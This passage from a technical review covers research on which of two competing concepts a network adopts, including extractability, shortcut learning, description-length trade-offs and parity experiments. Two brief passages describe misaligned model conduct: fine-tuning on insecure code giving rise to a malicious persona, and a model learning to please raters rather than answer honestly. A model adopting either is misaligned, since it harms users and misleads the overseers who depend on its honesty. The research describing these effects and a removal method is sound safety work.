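Lovering and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on many pairs of concepts. They tested whether codelengths measured beforehand predict which concept a model adopts, and how much contrary evidence it takes to change the outcome.

### Two concepts and four kinds of example

In each experiment, a model learns to give yes-or-no labels. The *target concept* always determines the label. The *spurious concept* usually goes with the target in the training data, but not always elsewhere. Suppose the label is whether a sentence is grammatical, the target concept is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious concept is that the noun just before the verb is singular. There are then four kinds of example:

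| Kind | Verb agrees (target) | Singular noun before verb (spurious) | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | 1 | The teachers of the boy sing. |
| Neither | No | No | 0 | The teachers of the boys sings. |
| Spurious-only | No | Yes | 0 | The teachers of the boy sings. |
| Target-only | Yes | No | 1 | The teachers of the boys sing. |

The training data start as an even mix of "both" and "neither" examples, for which the two concepts predict the same labels. Lovering and colleagues then make a share p of the data spurious-only, with p set to 0, 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50%. The spurious concept predicts the wrong label only for these spurious-only examples, because target-only examples never appear in training. A model that relied entirely on the spurious concept would therefore mislabel a share p of the training data, which is 20 sentences out of 2,000 when p is 1%.

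After training, errors on new spurious-only examples show that the model relies on the spurious concept. For language models, Lovering and colleagues recorded the smallest share p at which the F-score, which combines false alarms and misses, exceeded 0.99 on the whole test set. A lower share means the model needs less evidence to adopt the target.

Their predictor is *relative extractability*:

relative extractability = codelength of the spurious concept / codelength of the target concept

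A value above 1 means that the target is the easier concept. Each concept is measured separately, using an online code computed on examples that differ only in that concept. For the spurious concept, a classifier has to tell examples with only the spurious concept from examples with neither. For the target, it has to tell examples with both concepts from examples with only the spurious one.

### An artificial task

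Lovering and colleagues first trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious concept was always that the sequence contains a 2, and they tested four target concepts. Each training set had 200,000 sequences. Codelengths are in kilobits.

| Target concept | Codelength, spurious | Codelength, target | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
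| Contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| Begins with a duplicate | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.0024 |
| Has two equal neighbors | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.0015 |
| First number equals last | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.0009 |

When the target was "contains a 1", the network made no errors on any kind of example once 0.1% of the training data (200 sequences) was evidence against the spurious concept. The network kept making errors when the target was "first number equals last", even with a large share of such sequences in the data.

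The uniform code for 200,000 labels takes 200 kilobits, so the last two codelengths are worse than if the network had learned nothing. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the small early blocks, which leads to confident mistakes on the next block. The 397.64 figure therefore shows that the concept is very hard to learn from limited data, but its exact size means little. Measuring the same concept by distinguishing target-only examples from "neither" gave 607.46 kilobits, but the order of the four targets did not change. The experiment mainly contrasts one easy target with three very hard ones.

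### Twenty language datasets

For a finer comparison, Lovering and colleagues generated English sentences from simple grammars and trained models to judge whether each was grammatical. Seven datasets covered subject-verb agreement, and four covered words such as "ever", which need a suitable context ("no girl ever played" but not "a girl ever played"). Nine covered objects missing from their usual place, as in "I know what you recognized". The spurious concepts included sentence length, tense, the presence of certain words and whether the nouns were singular.

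They fine-tuned four pre-trained language models (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and a recurrent network that used GloVe, an older set of pre-trained word vectors. The table gives the rank correlation between the evidence each model needed and three possible predictors. A correlation of −1 would mean that the model always needs less evidence when the predictor is higher.

| Model | Relative extractability | Codelength of spurious concept alone | Codelength of target alone |
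|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GloVe network | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The target's own codelength is a poor predictor because it doesn't reflect how hard the spurious concept is. In two of the datasets, the target's codelength for BERT was almost the same, at 299 and 292 bits. But the spurious concept was much harder than the target in the first dataset, at 3,421 bits, and much easier in the second, at 15 bits, so relative extractability was 11.4 and 0.05.

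For RoBERTa and GPT-2, relative extractability has only a small advantage over the spurious concept's codelength alone. The choice of datasets may partly explain this. For BERT, codelengths ranged from 93 to 443 bits for the target concepts and from 12 to 3,421 bits for the spurious ones, so the ranking by relative extractability depends mostly on the spurious concept. Pairs whose targets vary more in codelength would test relative extractability better.

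BERT and T5 sometimes failed to adopt targets that they were able to learn. Both reached over 99% accuracy on every target when it had no competitor. The GloVe network reached that accuracy on only 11 of the 20 targets, which makes its correlation harder to interpret. When the target was much easier than the spurious concept, the pre-trained models adopted the target even if the training data didn't distinguish the two.

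The individual correlations are imprecise. A correlation of −0.50 across 20 independent datasets would be compatible with true values from about −0.1 to −0.8, and these datasets aren't independent because they share three grammatical rules. The result also depends on how one measures ease. When Lovering and colleagues replaced codelength with a closely related quantity, the area under the validation loss curve, the correlation for T5 strengthened to −0.81, but BERT's weakened to −0.64 and the GloVe network's disappeared (0.02).

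### Training the whole model or only a probe

Lovering and colleagues let all of the model's weights change while it learned each concept, so their codelengths measure how quickly the whole model learns a concept in isolation. Their experiments show that this predicts which concept the model adopts when two compete. They present this as a result about probing, and later work often cites it that way, but probes usually leave the model's weights fixed. Voita and Titov, for example, measure the codelength of labels given fixed representations.

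This is less surprising than a prediction from frozen activations would be, because the same model does the learning in both cases, and both kinds of example used to measure the target's codelength also appear in the later training. The prediction is still useful, since learning two concepts separately doesn't show what happens when they compete. But making it takes a lot of compute. An auditor has to fine-tune copies of the model about ten times per concept, once for each block of the online code.

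Frozen probes would take less compute, but the evidence about them is mixed. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied BERT's shortcut of treating overlapping words as a sign that one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned BERT both normally and with eight debiasing methods. These methods use a deliberately weak model to identify the shortcut and discourage the main model from relying on it. They then used a linear probe to predict whether two sentences overlapped, and measured its compression, which is the uniform codelength divided by the probe's codelength. Higher compression means that overlap is easier to read.

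| Version of BERT | Compression of the overlap label | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 39% |
| Fine-tuning with debiasing | 3.6–4.9 | 53–75% |

The debiased models relied less on overlap, yet overlap was easier to read from their representations, possibly because a model has to recognize overlap to discount it. Mendelson and Belinkov found that shortcuts tended to be easier to read from more robust models in six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, though each correlation was based on only six to eight models.

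Frozen probes were a better guide to gender bias in one study than in another. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov reduced gender bias during fine-tuning. The extractability of gender indicated the reduction better than a standard measure of bias in word vectors did, and it exposed some cases where the debiasing was superficial. In *MultiContrievers* (2024), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues probed 25 retrievers, models that turn queries and documents into vectors in order to match them. Gender was easier to extract than occupation, so by Lovering and colleagues' reasoning the retrievers might rely on gender. But the gender bias remained when Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed gender from the vectors, and they concluded that it came from the queries or the documents.

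All three studies probed models after fine-tuning, so they test whether a model relies on the concepts a probe can read from it. They don't test whether a frozen probe on a pre-trained model predicts which concepts the model will adopt during fine-tuning. A probe could predict this well even if it is unreliable for identifying what a model currently relies on.

### The same competition in reinforcement learning

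Reinforcement learning might favor different concepts than training on labels does. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) adapted the experiment to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They took a version of GPT-2 already fine-tuned on film reviews and gave it the openings of reviews to continue. A second model scored how positive the resulting text was. Positive text earned a high reward if the prompt contained the target concept, and negative text did if it didn't. They trained GPT-2 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the model's behavior.

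Most of the concepts were short additions to the start of the prompt. In one task, the target was a rating of at least 6 out of 10 and the spurious concept was the word "review". The table shows the three tasks whose targets were hardest relative to the spurious concept. Codelengths are in bits, and the last column is the share of spurious-only prompts needed for a high reward on new spurious-only prompts.

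| Target concept | Spurious concept | Codelength, spurious | Codelength, target | Relative extractability | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Begins with "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Rating of at least 6 | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Even number of spaces near the start | Begins with a dash | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 0.5 |

In the tasks with the most extractable targets, GPT-2 needed no spurious-only prompts in training. When the training data had none, the average reward on spurious-only and target-only prompts rose with relative extractability across the tasks. Supervised fine-tuning showed the same pattern.

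The progression from 0.01 to 0.5 is weaker evidence than it looks. The ratios of 0.65 and 0.57 each have an uncertainty of 0.05, so the first two tasks may be about equally difficult. In the task about spaces, the reward on "both" prompts dropped sharply when the share was high. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. That policy earns a high reward on spurious-only prompts without using either concept, so the model may not have adopted the target at 0.5. Lovering and colleagues' criterion avoids this problem because it also requires good performance on "both" examples.

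The results on target-only prompts were also mixed. In the rating task, the reward on these prompts rose as the share of spurious-only prompts increased, which suggests that the model had learned to use the rating. In most of the other tasks, the reward didn't rise. The model may have learned a separate response for each of the three kinds of prompt in its training data, which would leave it with no rule for target-only prompts.

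Cruz and colleagues excluded runs in which the final model failed to earn a high reward on "neither" prompts, because training hadn't produced a good policy. They think this reflects normal practice, since developers usually keep a fine-tuned model only if it improves on the original. But the results therefore cover only successful training. If runs with hard targets fail more often, the exclusions could also change the apparent relationship between extractability and adoption.

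Similar patterns appeared with GPT-2-large and in a task based on toxic text, although the GPT-2-large analysis had to use the smaller model's codelengths. In a small transformer trained by reinforcement learning on a version of the number task with ten digits instead of 50,000 symbols, the relative extractability of "first equals last" was 0.29, compared with 0.0009 in the original. The difficulty of a concept described in the same words can therefore vary greatly with the inputs and the network.

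Both sets of experiments used language models with fewer than a billion parameters and one spurious concept at a time, whereas real fine-tuning data may contain many, including some that nobody has thought to measure. The experiments also kept the amount of training data fixed within each set of comparisons, although the size of the dataset can change which concept a model adopts.

### A partly conflicting result from question answering

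In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) tested shortcuts in more realistic data. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to find the answer to a question in a passage, using only training examples on which three shortcuts all worked. The shortcuts were looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence most similar to the question, and picking the only phrase of the right type, such as a date. They then tested the models on new questions on which only one shortcut worked, to see which one the models preferred. Both models preferred the first-sentence shortcut on both datasets.

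The shortcut a model preferred usually had the shortest codelength, which Shinoda and colleagues measured by training whole models on datasets of equal size, each with only one working shortcut. On questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset, BERT's codelength was 6.3 kilobits for the first-sentence shortcut and about 12 for each of the others. The exception was RoBERTa on the SQuAD dataset, where the model preferred the first-sentence shortcut even though the similar-sentence shortcut had the shortest codelength (3.7 kilobits, against 4.2 for the first-sentence shortcut).

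On multiple-choice questions, the models at first tended to choose the option that shared the most words with the passage and question. Later in training, they relied more on whether an option contained a particular word that was correlated with the correct answer. For BERT on the RACE dataset, the codelength of this second shortcut was an eighth that of the first, so codelength predicted which shortcut the model eventually relied on but not which it used initially. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that language models may already be able to compare words, while they need hundreds of training steps to learn a correlation specific to one dataset.

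In their last experiment, they varied the share of training questions on which a shortcut fails, to find the share at which BERT did equally well whether or not the shortcut worked. That share was 70% for the first-sentence shortcut, 80% for the correlated word and 90% for shared words. With the other two shortcuts, the scores stayed unequal at almost every share. Shortcuts that were easier to learn therefore needed fewer counterexamples, which appears to contradict Lovering and colleagues, who found that they needed more.

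The different criteria probably explain much of the conflict. In Lovering and colleagues' tasks, the target concept gives the right label for every example, so near-perfect performance implies that the model has adopted it. Question answering has no such simple target, and a question that closely resembles the sentence containing its answer may be easier even for a model that doesn't use the resemblance as a shortcut. Scores would then remain unequal. Scores can also become equal because the model learns a new bias. If 70% of the answers lie outside the first sentence, a model can learn to favor later sentences, which is presumably easy for the same reason that the original shortcut was. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against relative extractability as a predictor of adoption, but it does show that an easy shortcut isn't necessarily the hardest one to correct by adding counterexamples.

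### Changing how easy a concept is

Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown that extractability causes adoption. Their concepts differ in many ways besides codelength, and some other difference could explain the results. They propose making a concept easier to extract before fine-tuning, for instance by training the model to parse sentences, and then checking whether the model adopts the concept more readily.

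In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied ease directly in networks trained from scratch. Each input was a list of 100 numbers that combined two hidden quantities, a core that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that predicted it less often. Multiplying the shortcut's contribution to the input by a constant makes it stand out more but doesn't change how well it predicts the label. When the shortcut was made 64 times as strong as the core, networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, even though it predicted the label only 85% of the time.

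Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer produced it, and deeper networks were more biased. Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in an image classifier, where the colors of a circle and a square predicted the label. The classifier favored the larger shape even when its color was less predictive. These experiments show that a model can adopt a concept because it is easier, but they make one concept easier by design and don't test whether codelength is the right measure of ease.

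In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that varied both ease and evidence. They trained transformers with about two million parameters on facts about invented people, such as their birthplaces, written in two artificial languages. The models sometimes learned a fact in one language but failed to recall it in the other. Blum and colleagues suspected this happened when a model learned to tell the languages apart before it learned the facts.

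To test this, Blum and colleagues made the two languages easier to tell apart by writing one in lowercase and the other in capitals. The comparison models read the same examples, also character by character, but with both languages in lowercase. Facts transferred better between the languages in the comparison models. In a separate test, they changed how well the language predicted the answer by adding new facts that either evened out or exaggerated differences in how often each city or year appeared in the two languages. Transfer was worst when they exaggerated the differences. Both results fit Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis, although a failure to transfer facts is less direct evidence of reliance on the easy concept than a wrong label.

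For larger models, Blum and colleagues have only correlational evidence. In four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, factual answers were more consistent between English and languages that shared more of its vocabulary, with correlations from 0.43 to 0.85. Shared vocabulary may improve consistency by making languages harder to tell apart, but it could also help in other ways.

The training procedure can change adoption as well. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, studied models of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters whose fine-tuning data had an unwanted side effect. For example, training a model to write insecure code can also make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They treat the malicious persona as a spurious concept that goes with the coding task in the training data. Their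 method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally, by adding a small correction to each of its weight matrices.
2. In each correction, find the pair of input and output directions that accounts for the largest part of the change. If the persona is consistent across examples while the task is varied, this pair should mostly reflect the persona.
3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the original model, removing from every update the part that lies along that pair.

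The method keeps what the original model had already learned along those directions and only stops training from adding to it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it eliminated the malicious answers while keeping 98% of the normally fine-tuned model's performance on the coding task. In the smaller model, trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misaligned answers by a factor of about five.

Both rounds of fine-tuning start from the same model and use the same data, so a frozen probe on the original model would give the same codelength for the persona in both, even though the model adopts the persona only in the ordinary round. A whole-model codelength could reflect this difference if the researchers computed it with the same restriction on updates. Anyone using relative extractability to predict adoption should therefore measure it with the training method the developers plan to use.

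## Training experiments that vary the amount of data and the complexity of the concepts

The concept a network adopts can change as its training set grows, even if the new examples are of the same kind as the old ones. Marty and colleagues use a simple calculation to explain this change and predict the dataset size at which it happens.

### A fixed cost and a cost per example

Suppose a sender first describes a rule for predicting labels to a receiver, and then uses the rule to encode N labels. The expected length of the whole message is

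J(N) = L + N · ℓ

where L is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, and ℓ is the rule's average loss per label. L is a fixed cost, while the second term grows with the dataset.

Now compare a simple rule, with costs L₁ and ℓ₁, and a more complex but more accurate rule, with costs L₂ and ℓ₂. The two messages are equally long when L₁ + N · ℓ₁ = L₂ + N · ℓ₂, so the complex rule becomes the cheaper one above

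N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

For example, if the simple rule takes 200 bits plus 0.30 bits per example, and the complex rule takes 1,400 bits plus 0.05 bits per example, the two totals are equal at N* = 1,200 / 0.25 = 4,800 examples.

| Examples | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 bits | 1,450 bits |
| 4,800 | 1,640 | 1,640 |
| 20,000 | 6,200 | 2,400 |

Marty and colleagues hypothesize that a network trained on N examples learns the rule with the shortest message. Ordinary training doesn't calculate message lengths, so the hypothesis needs experimental support.

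If both rules predict the training labels equally well, ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ is zero and the switch never happens. Suppose honest answers and pleasing ones always earn the same reward, and pleasing people is easier to learn than honesty. If the hypothesis carries over to training on rewards, more data of the same kind would not make the model honest.

The formula also suggests why Lovering and colleagues' models needed more counterexamples when the target concept was relatively hard. If 1% of 2,000 sentences contradict the spurious concept, a rule that uses only that concept loses at least 0.07 bits per sentence, or about 140 bits in total. The target concept has no such loss, so the model should use it if its fixed penalty is less than 140 bits higher. With 10% counterexamples, that margin grows to about 750 bits.

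In this calculation, the point at which the switch happens depends on the difference between the fixed terms, whereas relative extractability is a ratio of codelengths. Fixed terms of 20 and 140 bits have the same ratio as 200 and 1,400 bits, but with the losses from the example above, the switch would happen at 480 examples instead of 4,800.

More data can also make a network less reliable. Suppose a third rule uses a complicated cue that works only in the training data, and takes 5,400 bits plus 0.03 per example. Above 200,000 examples, it would take fewer bits in total than the second rule, and the network would switch to it. If only the second rule works in new conditions, the network would use a rule that works there only when trained on between 4,800 and 200,000 examples.

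### Colored digits

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on images of handwritten digits, which a small network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Besides the digit's shape, an image could contain two other clues: the digit's color and a watermark in the last column of pixels. The images came from two sources. In the first, green went with "low" and red with "high", and in the second the colors were reversed.

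In one scenario, 75% of the images came from the first source and no image had a watermark. Color alone therefore predicted the label correctly for 75% of them, while shape determined it completely. The theory predicts that the network relies on color when it has few examples and on shape when it has many.

In the other scenario, each source supplied half of the images, so color alone was useless. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time, and then chose the colors to match the resulting labels. A network that could identify an image's source could therefore predict the label from the color without errors, but identifying the source required memorizing 100 watermark patterns, 50 for each source. Here the theory predicts that the network relies on shape at first, then switches with more data to a rule that would fail if the watermarks changed.

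They estimated the two costs of each rule as follows:

1. Shuffle every clue the rule doesn't use, so that a network can learn only from the others.
2. Train networks from scratch on larger and larger sets of these images, and plot their loss on new images.
3. Take the area between this learning curve and its final level as the fixed cost L.
4. Take the finished network's average loss on images from the original mixture as ℓ.

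The area in the third step is essentially the excess description length, so a rule needs few fixed bits if the network learns it from few examples. Marty and colleagues also included half-learned versions of each rule, which need fewer fixed bits but have a higher loss. In the numerical example, a rough version of the complex rule that takes 600 bits plus 0.20 bits per example would start to give a shorter total description than the simple rule at 4,000 examples, somewhat before the full version does.

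Shuffling one clue at a time in the test images and measuring how far accuracy fell showed which clue a trained network used. The observed switch is the dataset size at which shuffling one clue starts to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across versions of the task with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 and were also close in absolute terms. Networks switched to shape at smaller dataset sizes when color was a noisier guide to the label, and kept using shape up to larger sizes when there were more watermarks to memorize.

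This is strong evidence that you can predict when one concept will displace the other from the number of examples a network needs to learn each one separately. It is weaker evidence that networks minimize a description length, since the estimate of the fixed part of that length depends on the learning algorithm. Yang and colleagues found that a very similar area had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss across 540 image classifiers. That correlation is partly built in, because both quantities subtract the training loss from losses on examples the network hadn't yet trained on, so it doesn't confirm that the area measures complexity.

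The digit experiments also had favorable conditions, because the researchers knew all the clues in advance and could shuffle each one separately. They used only networks with two hidden layers and random starting weights, since every point on a learning curve required training a new network.

### Gradual switches

The theory predicts that a network switches from one clue to another at N*, but the real networks changed gradually and used both clues for a while. Marty and colleagues point out that their candidate rules rely on separate clues, whereas a network can combine clues.

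A network may also keep a simpler concept after it has learned one that predicts the label better. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of bits. One concept always determined the label, and a simpler, spurious concept usually agreed with the label. Most neurons specialized in one concept or the other. After a network had learned the better concept, its neurons for the spurious one largely remained, and a classifier on the last layer could still read the spurious concept from them. This is another reason a concept that can be read from a network may not govern its output.

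Qiu and colleagues also found that the spurious concept delayed learning of the better one. The delay was longer when the spurious concept was simpler, and it rose sharply once the agreement between the two concepts passed a threshold. Even a spurious concept nearly as complex as the better one caused a substantial delay. Measuring the difficulty of each concept alone leaves out this competition. Its effect can't have been large in the digit experiments, because the observed switches didn't come well after the predicted ones, but it might matter more in other tasks.

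### How strongly a concept shows in the data

A concept can also be easy because it stands out in the input. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a concept's *availability*, how easily a model can extract and use it, from its predictivity, how well it predicts the label. When they amplified a shortcut in the input, their networks relied on it more, though the length of a program that computes the shortcut would hardly change. An online code can reflect the effect of amplification because it depends on how the network itself learns, but an abstract measure of the rule's complexity would not.

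Their theoretical analysis shows how availability trades off against predictivity in a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear type. Let a be a concept's strength in the input, and let the concept's average value be μ standard deviations above zero for one label and μ below for the other. The network favors the concept with the larger a · μ. A concept that predicts the label 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that predicts it 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network therefore favors the less predictive concept if that concept is more than about 1.24 times as strong as the other. This result depends on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The same analysis finds no bias in a linear network.

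Hermann and colleagues similarly found that image classifiers labeling photographs of water birds and land birds relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. On photographs where the bird and the background suggested different labels, accuracy improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took out its color. These changes made the background less available without changing its predictivity.

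Park, Okawa and colleagues, in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), studied a related property in models that generate images. They define the *concept signal* of concept i as

σᵢ = |∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ|

where z lists the values of all the concepts and G is the process that turns them into an image. The signal is the amount by which the image changes when only concept i changes. An image generator trains by reducing its errors across all pixels, so it gains more from learning a concept that affects the pixels strongly.

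Park and colleagues trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, and then asked for small blue ones. They defined learning speed as one divided by the number of training steps until 80% of the images were correct. The generators learned color faster when the red and blue were further apart, and size faster when the large and small circles differed more. If one of these differences was much stronger than the other, a generator at first drew circles with the right value for that concept but the wrong value for the other. Adjusting the colors and sizes could therefore change which concept a generator learned first.

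The number of steps also depends on what counts as having learned a concept. After about 6,000 training steps, Park and colleagues could make the generator draw small blue circles by adding the components for "blue" and "small" to its activations. Ordinary prompts worked only after about 8,000 steps, and in some runs they never did. In a test with photographs of faces, such interventions could produce images of women with hats after about 500,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still couldn't after 2 million. Testing only with prompts would have made these concepts seem harder to learn than they were.

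### Hidden parities and the training budget

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) varied complexity and predictivity with a version of the task that Whitney and colleagues used to make learning curves cross. The label depends on whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1, a rule called a *k-parity*, where k is the number of bits that count. Paren set k to half of the d input bits, so a larger d gives a harder concept. Adding noise makes the concept less predictive.

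Parities can be much harder for a neural network to learn than they are in principle. With 18 input bits, there are 48,620 ways to choose the nine that determine the parity, so fewer than 16 bits are enough to specify the right choice. Gaussian elimination would find it from about 20 examples, while neural networks trained by gradient descent need thousands.

Paren compared a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers, with a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models. With 8,000 examples, the MLP reliably learned parities of up to 16 input bits, and with 80,000 it could learn parities of up to 22. This fits the prediction that more data lets a model learn more complex concepts.

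The transformer's results depended on how long it trained. The table shows its accuracy on an 18-bit parity, first with 10,000 training steps for every dataset and then with a number of steps proportional to the number of examples. Guessing would score 50%.

| Examples | Fixed steps: training | Fixed steps: test | Proportional steps: training | Proportional steps: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
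| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

Both experiments used the same number of steps for 8,000 examples, so the difference of about five points in test accuracy gives an idea of how much runs vary. With a fixed number of steps, the transformer memorized the smallest dataset and made no progress on the largest, even on the training examples. With more training, it learned the concept perfectly from 80,000 examples. Marty and colleagues' formula therefore applies to networks that have trained until they stop improving, as theirs did. If training stops early, adding data can prevent the network from learning a complex concept.

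Paren also argues that larger datasets slow the transformer down even when the number of steps grows in proportion. With 22 input bits, the transformer reached 90.4% training accuracy on 24,000 examples but only 77.1% on 240,000. However, its test accuracy was higher with the larger dataset, at 70.2% compared with 59.7%. The higher training accuracy on the smaller dataset probably reflects memorization, so this comparison doesn't show that the transformer learned the parity more slowly from the larger one.

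*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for such a slowdown. A two-layer network learned the parity of 6 out of 20 bits in 1,500 steps from 16,384 examples, but took more than 2,000 steps when it trained on all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each step used the whole dataset, so the smaller one reduced the total computation about 100-fold. Liu and colleagues attribute the speedup to chance imbalances in small samples, which make the second layer's weights grow faster and so speed up learning in the first layer. In support of this, they found that training on a small dataset with random labels gave a similar speedup, though random labels contain no information about the parity. Adjusting the layers' initial weights or learning rates removed much of the difference between small and large datasets.

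A concept can therefore be hard in two separate ways, by requiring many examples or by requiring a lot of training. Codelength and sample complexity measure the need for examples, while Park and colleagues' learning speed measures the need for training. A developer who fine-tunes for a fixed number of steps may need to know both.

### Exceptions to the preference for simple concepts

Another of Paren's experiments conflicts with the idea that an easier competitor makes a hard concept less likely to be adopted. Each input contained five weak concepts, which predicted the label 60% of the time, and one strong concept, which always predicted it. All six were parities. With 8,000 examples, both architectures failed to use strong concepts of 10 or more bits when the weak concepts had 4 or 6 bits each, but they used strong concepts of up to 12 bits when the weak concepts had only 2 bits each and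 so were easier.

One possible reason is that smaller weak concepts also add fewer bits to the input. Five concepts of 2 bits add 10 bits for the network to search through or use for memorization, and five concepts of 6 bits add 30. If this is the reason, the experiment shows that changing one concept can make another easier or harder to find in ways that their separate codelengths don't capture, but it doesn't refute the effect of competition.

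In a simpler experiment with only two parities, the networks behaved more as Marty and colleagues would expect. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures used the more predictive concept at every complexity level Paren tried, although the transformer again needed more steps for the larger datasets.

Noise in the inputs can also change which rule predicts the labels best. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, flipped random bits in the training inputs but kept the labels of the original inputs. They then tested whether transformers trained on this data had learned the true rule, which gives the correct labels for clean inputs. They measured a rule's complexity by its *sensitivity*, the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. The rule that best predicts labels from noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true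 rule. Across 3,200 random rules that depended on 5 to 8 bits, transformers usually came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but failed to learn the true rule.

In these cases the models may have learned the simpler rule only because it was more accurate on the training data. So Peters and colleagues constructed a case in which the true rule and a much less sensitive one were about equally accurate on noisy inputs. The transformers still learned the less sensitive rule. They could learn the true rule when the researchers added a loss term that favored sensitive rules, but only if the term had about the right weight.

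Yet some transformers did learn a parity of four bits from noisy inputs. Its sensitivity is 4, at least as high as that of a typical rule in the random set. But for parity, unlike the random rules, no simpler rule predicts the labels better from noisy inputs. So complexity alone didn't prevent the transformers from learning a rule. It mattered when a simpler rule was about as accurate, as the two-part cost also implies.

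### Hardness for a particular learner

Which of two concepts is harder can depend on the architecture. In Paren's experiments, noise reduced the MLP's accuracy more than the transformer's, while additional bits reduced the transformer's more. A short, noisy parity could therefore be easier than a long, clean one for the transformer but harder for the MLP. The architecture may not be the only cause, since the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters and used a different learning rate and regularization. For predicting what a given model will learn, though, the architecture, size and training settings all count as part of the learner.

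Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training reduces the fixed number of bits needed for complex concepts because the weights already contain some of the necessary structure, but they didn't test this. In the numerical example, if pre-training reduced the bits needed for the complex rule from 1,400 to 500 and left the simple rule at 200, the model would switch to the complex rule at 1,200 examples instead of 4,800. If it reduced both by the same number of bits, the switch would stay at 4,800. Developers therefore couldn't predict when a model will adopt the concept they want it to learn by measuring that concept alone.

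A statement such as "honesty is easier than flattery" is incomplete unless it specifies the model, the data and the training method. If only the number of examples changes and the model still trains until it stops improving, researchers can predict the new outcome from the same fixed costs and losses. If a concept becomes less predictive, they have to measure its loss again, and probably its fixed cost too, because noise slows learning. If the architecture changes, or the concept stands out more or less in the data, they need new learning curves, because either change could change which concept is easier.

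## Observational studies of trained language models

Researchers chose the competing concepts in the training experiments, but they don't in an ordinary language model, so it is harder to tell what a measurement predicts and why. Some studies have tested whether measurements made before or during training predict how well or how fast a model learns. Others have tested whether models rely more on concepts that are easier to read from their activations.

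### Predicting performance from probes

In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) used probes to predict how well a model would do after fine-tuning. They took five pre-trained models of BERT's generation and made 20 damaged copies by training four of them further on scrambled Wikipedia text. They probed all 12 layers of each model for seven linguistic properties, such as tense, which gave 84 accuracies per model. From these accuracies, they used linear regression to predict the model's fine-tuned scores on six tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the regression used the best three of the 84 accuracies, its error was 42 to 81% lower than when it used random numbers instead.

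These percentages probably overstate how much the probes reveal. There are about 95,000 ways to choose three accuracies out of 84, so with only 25 models some choices will fit well by chance, even with cross-validation. When Zhu and colleagues instead used all 12 layers for a single linguistic property, the average reduction was 38 to 43%. But if the comparison regression also had 12 random numbers per model and only 20 models to fit them to, it would have overfitted so badly that predicting the average score for every model should reduce its error by about 40%. Training on scrambled text also probably lowers both probe accuracy and fine-tuned scores in the damaged copies, so the regression may mostly have detected the damage.

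In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) predict whether a partly trained model will answer a particular question correctly. They had a checkpoint of the open model OLMo3-7B answer each question eight times, and trained probes to predict the share of correct answers from the model's activations on the question alone. Their score is roughly the probability that a probe ranks a question the model can answer above one it can't, so random ranking would score 0.5.

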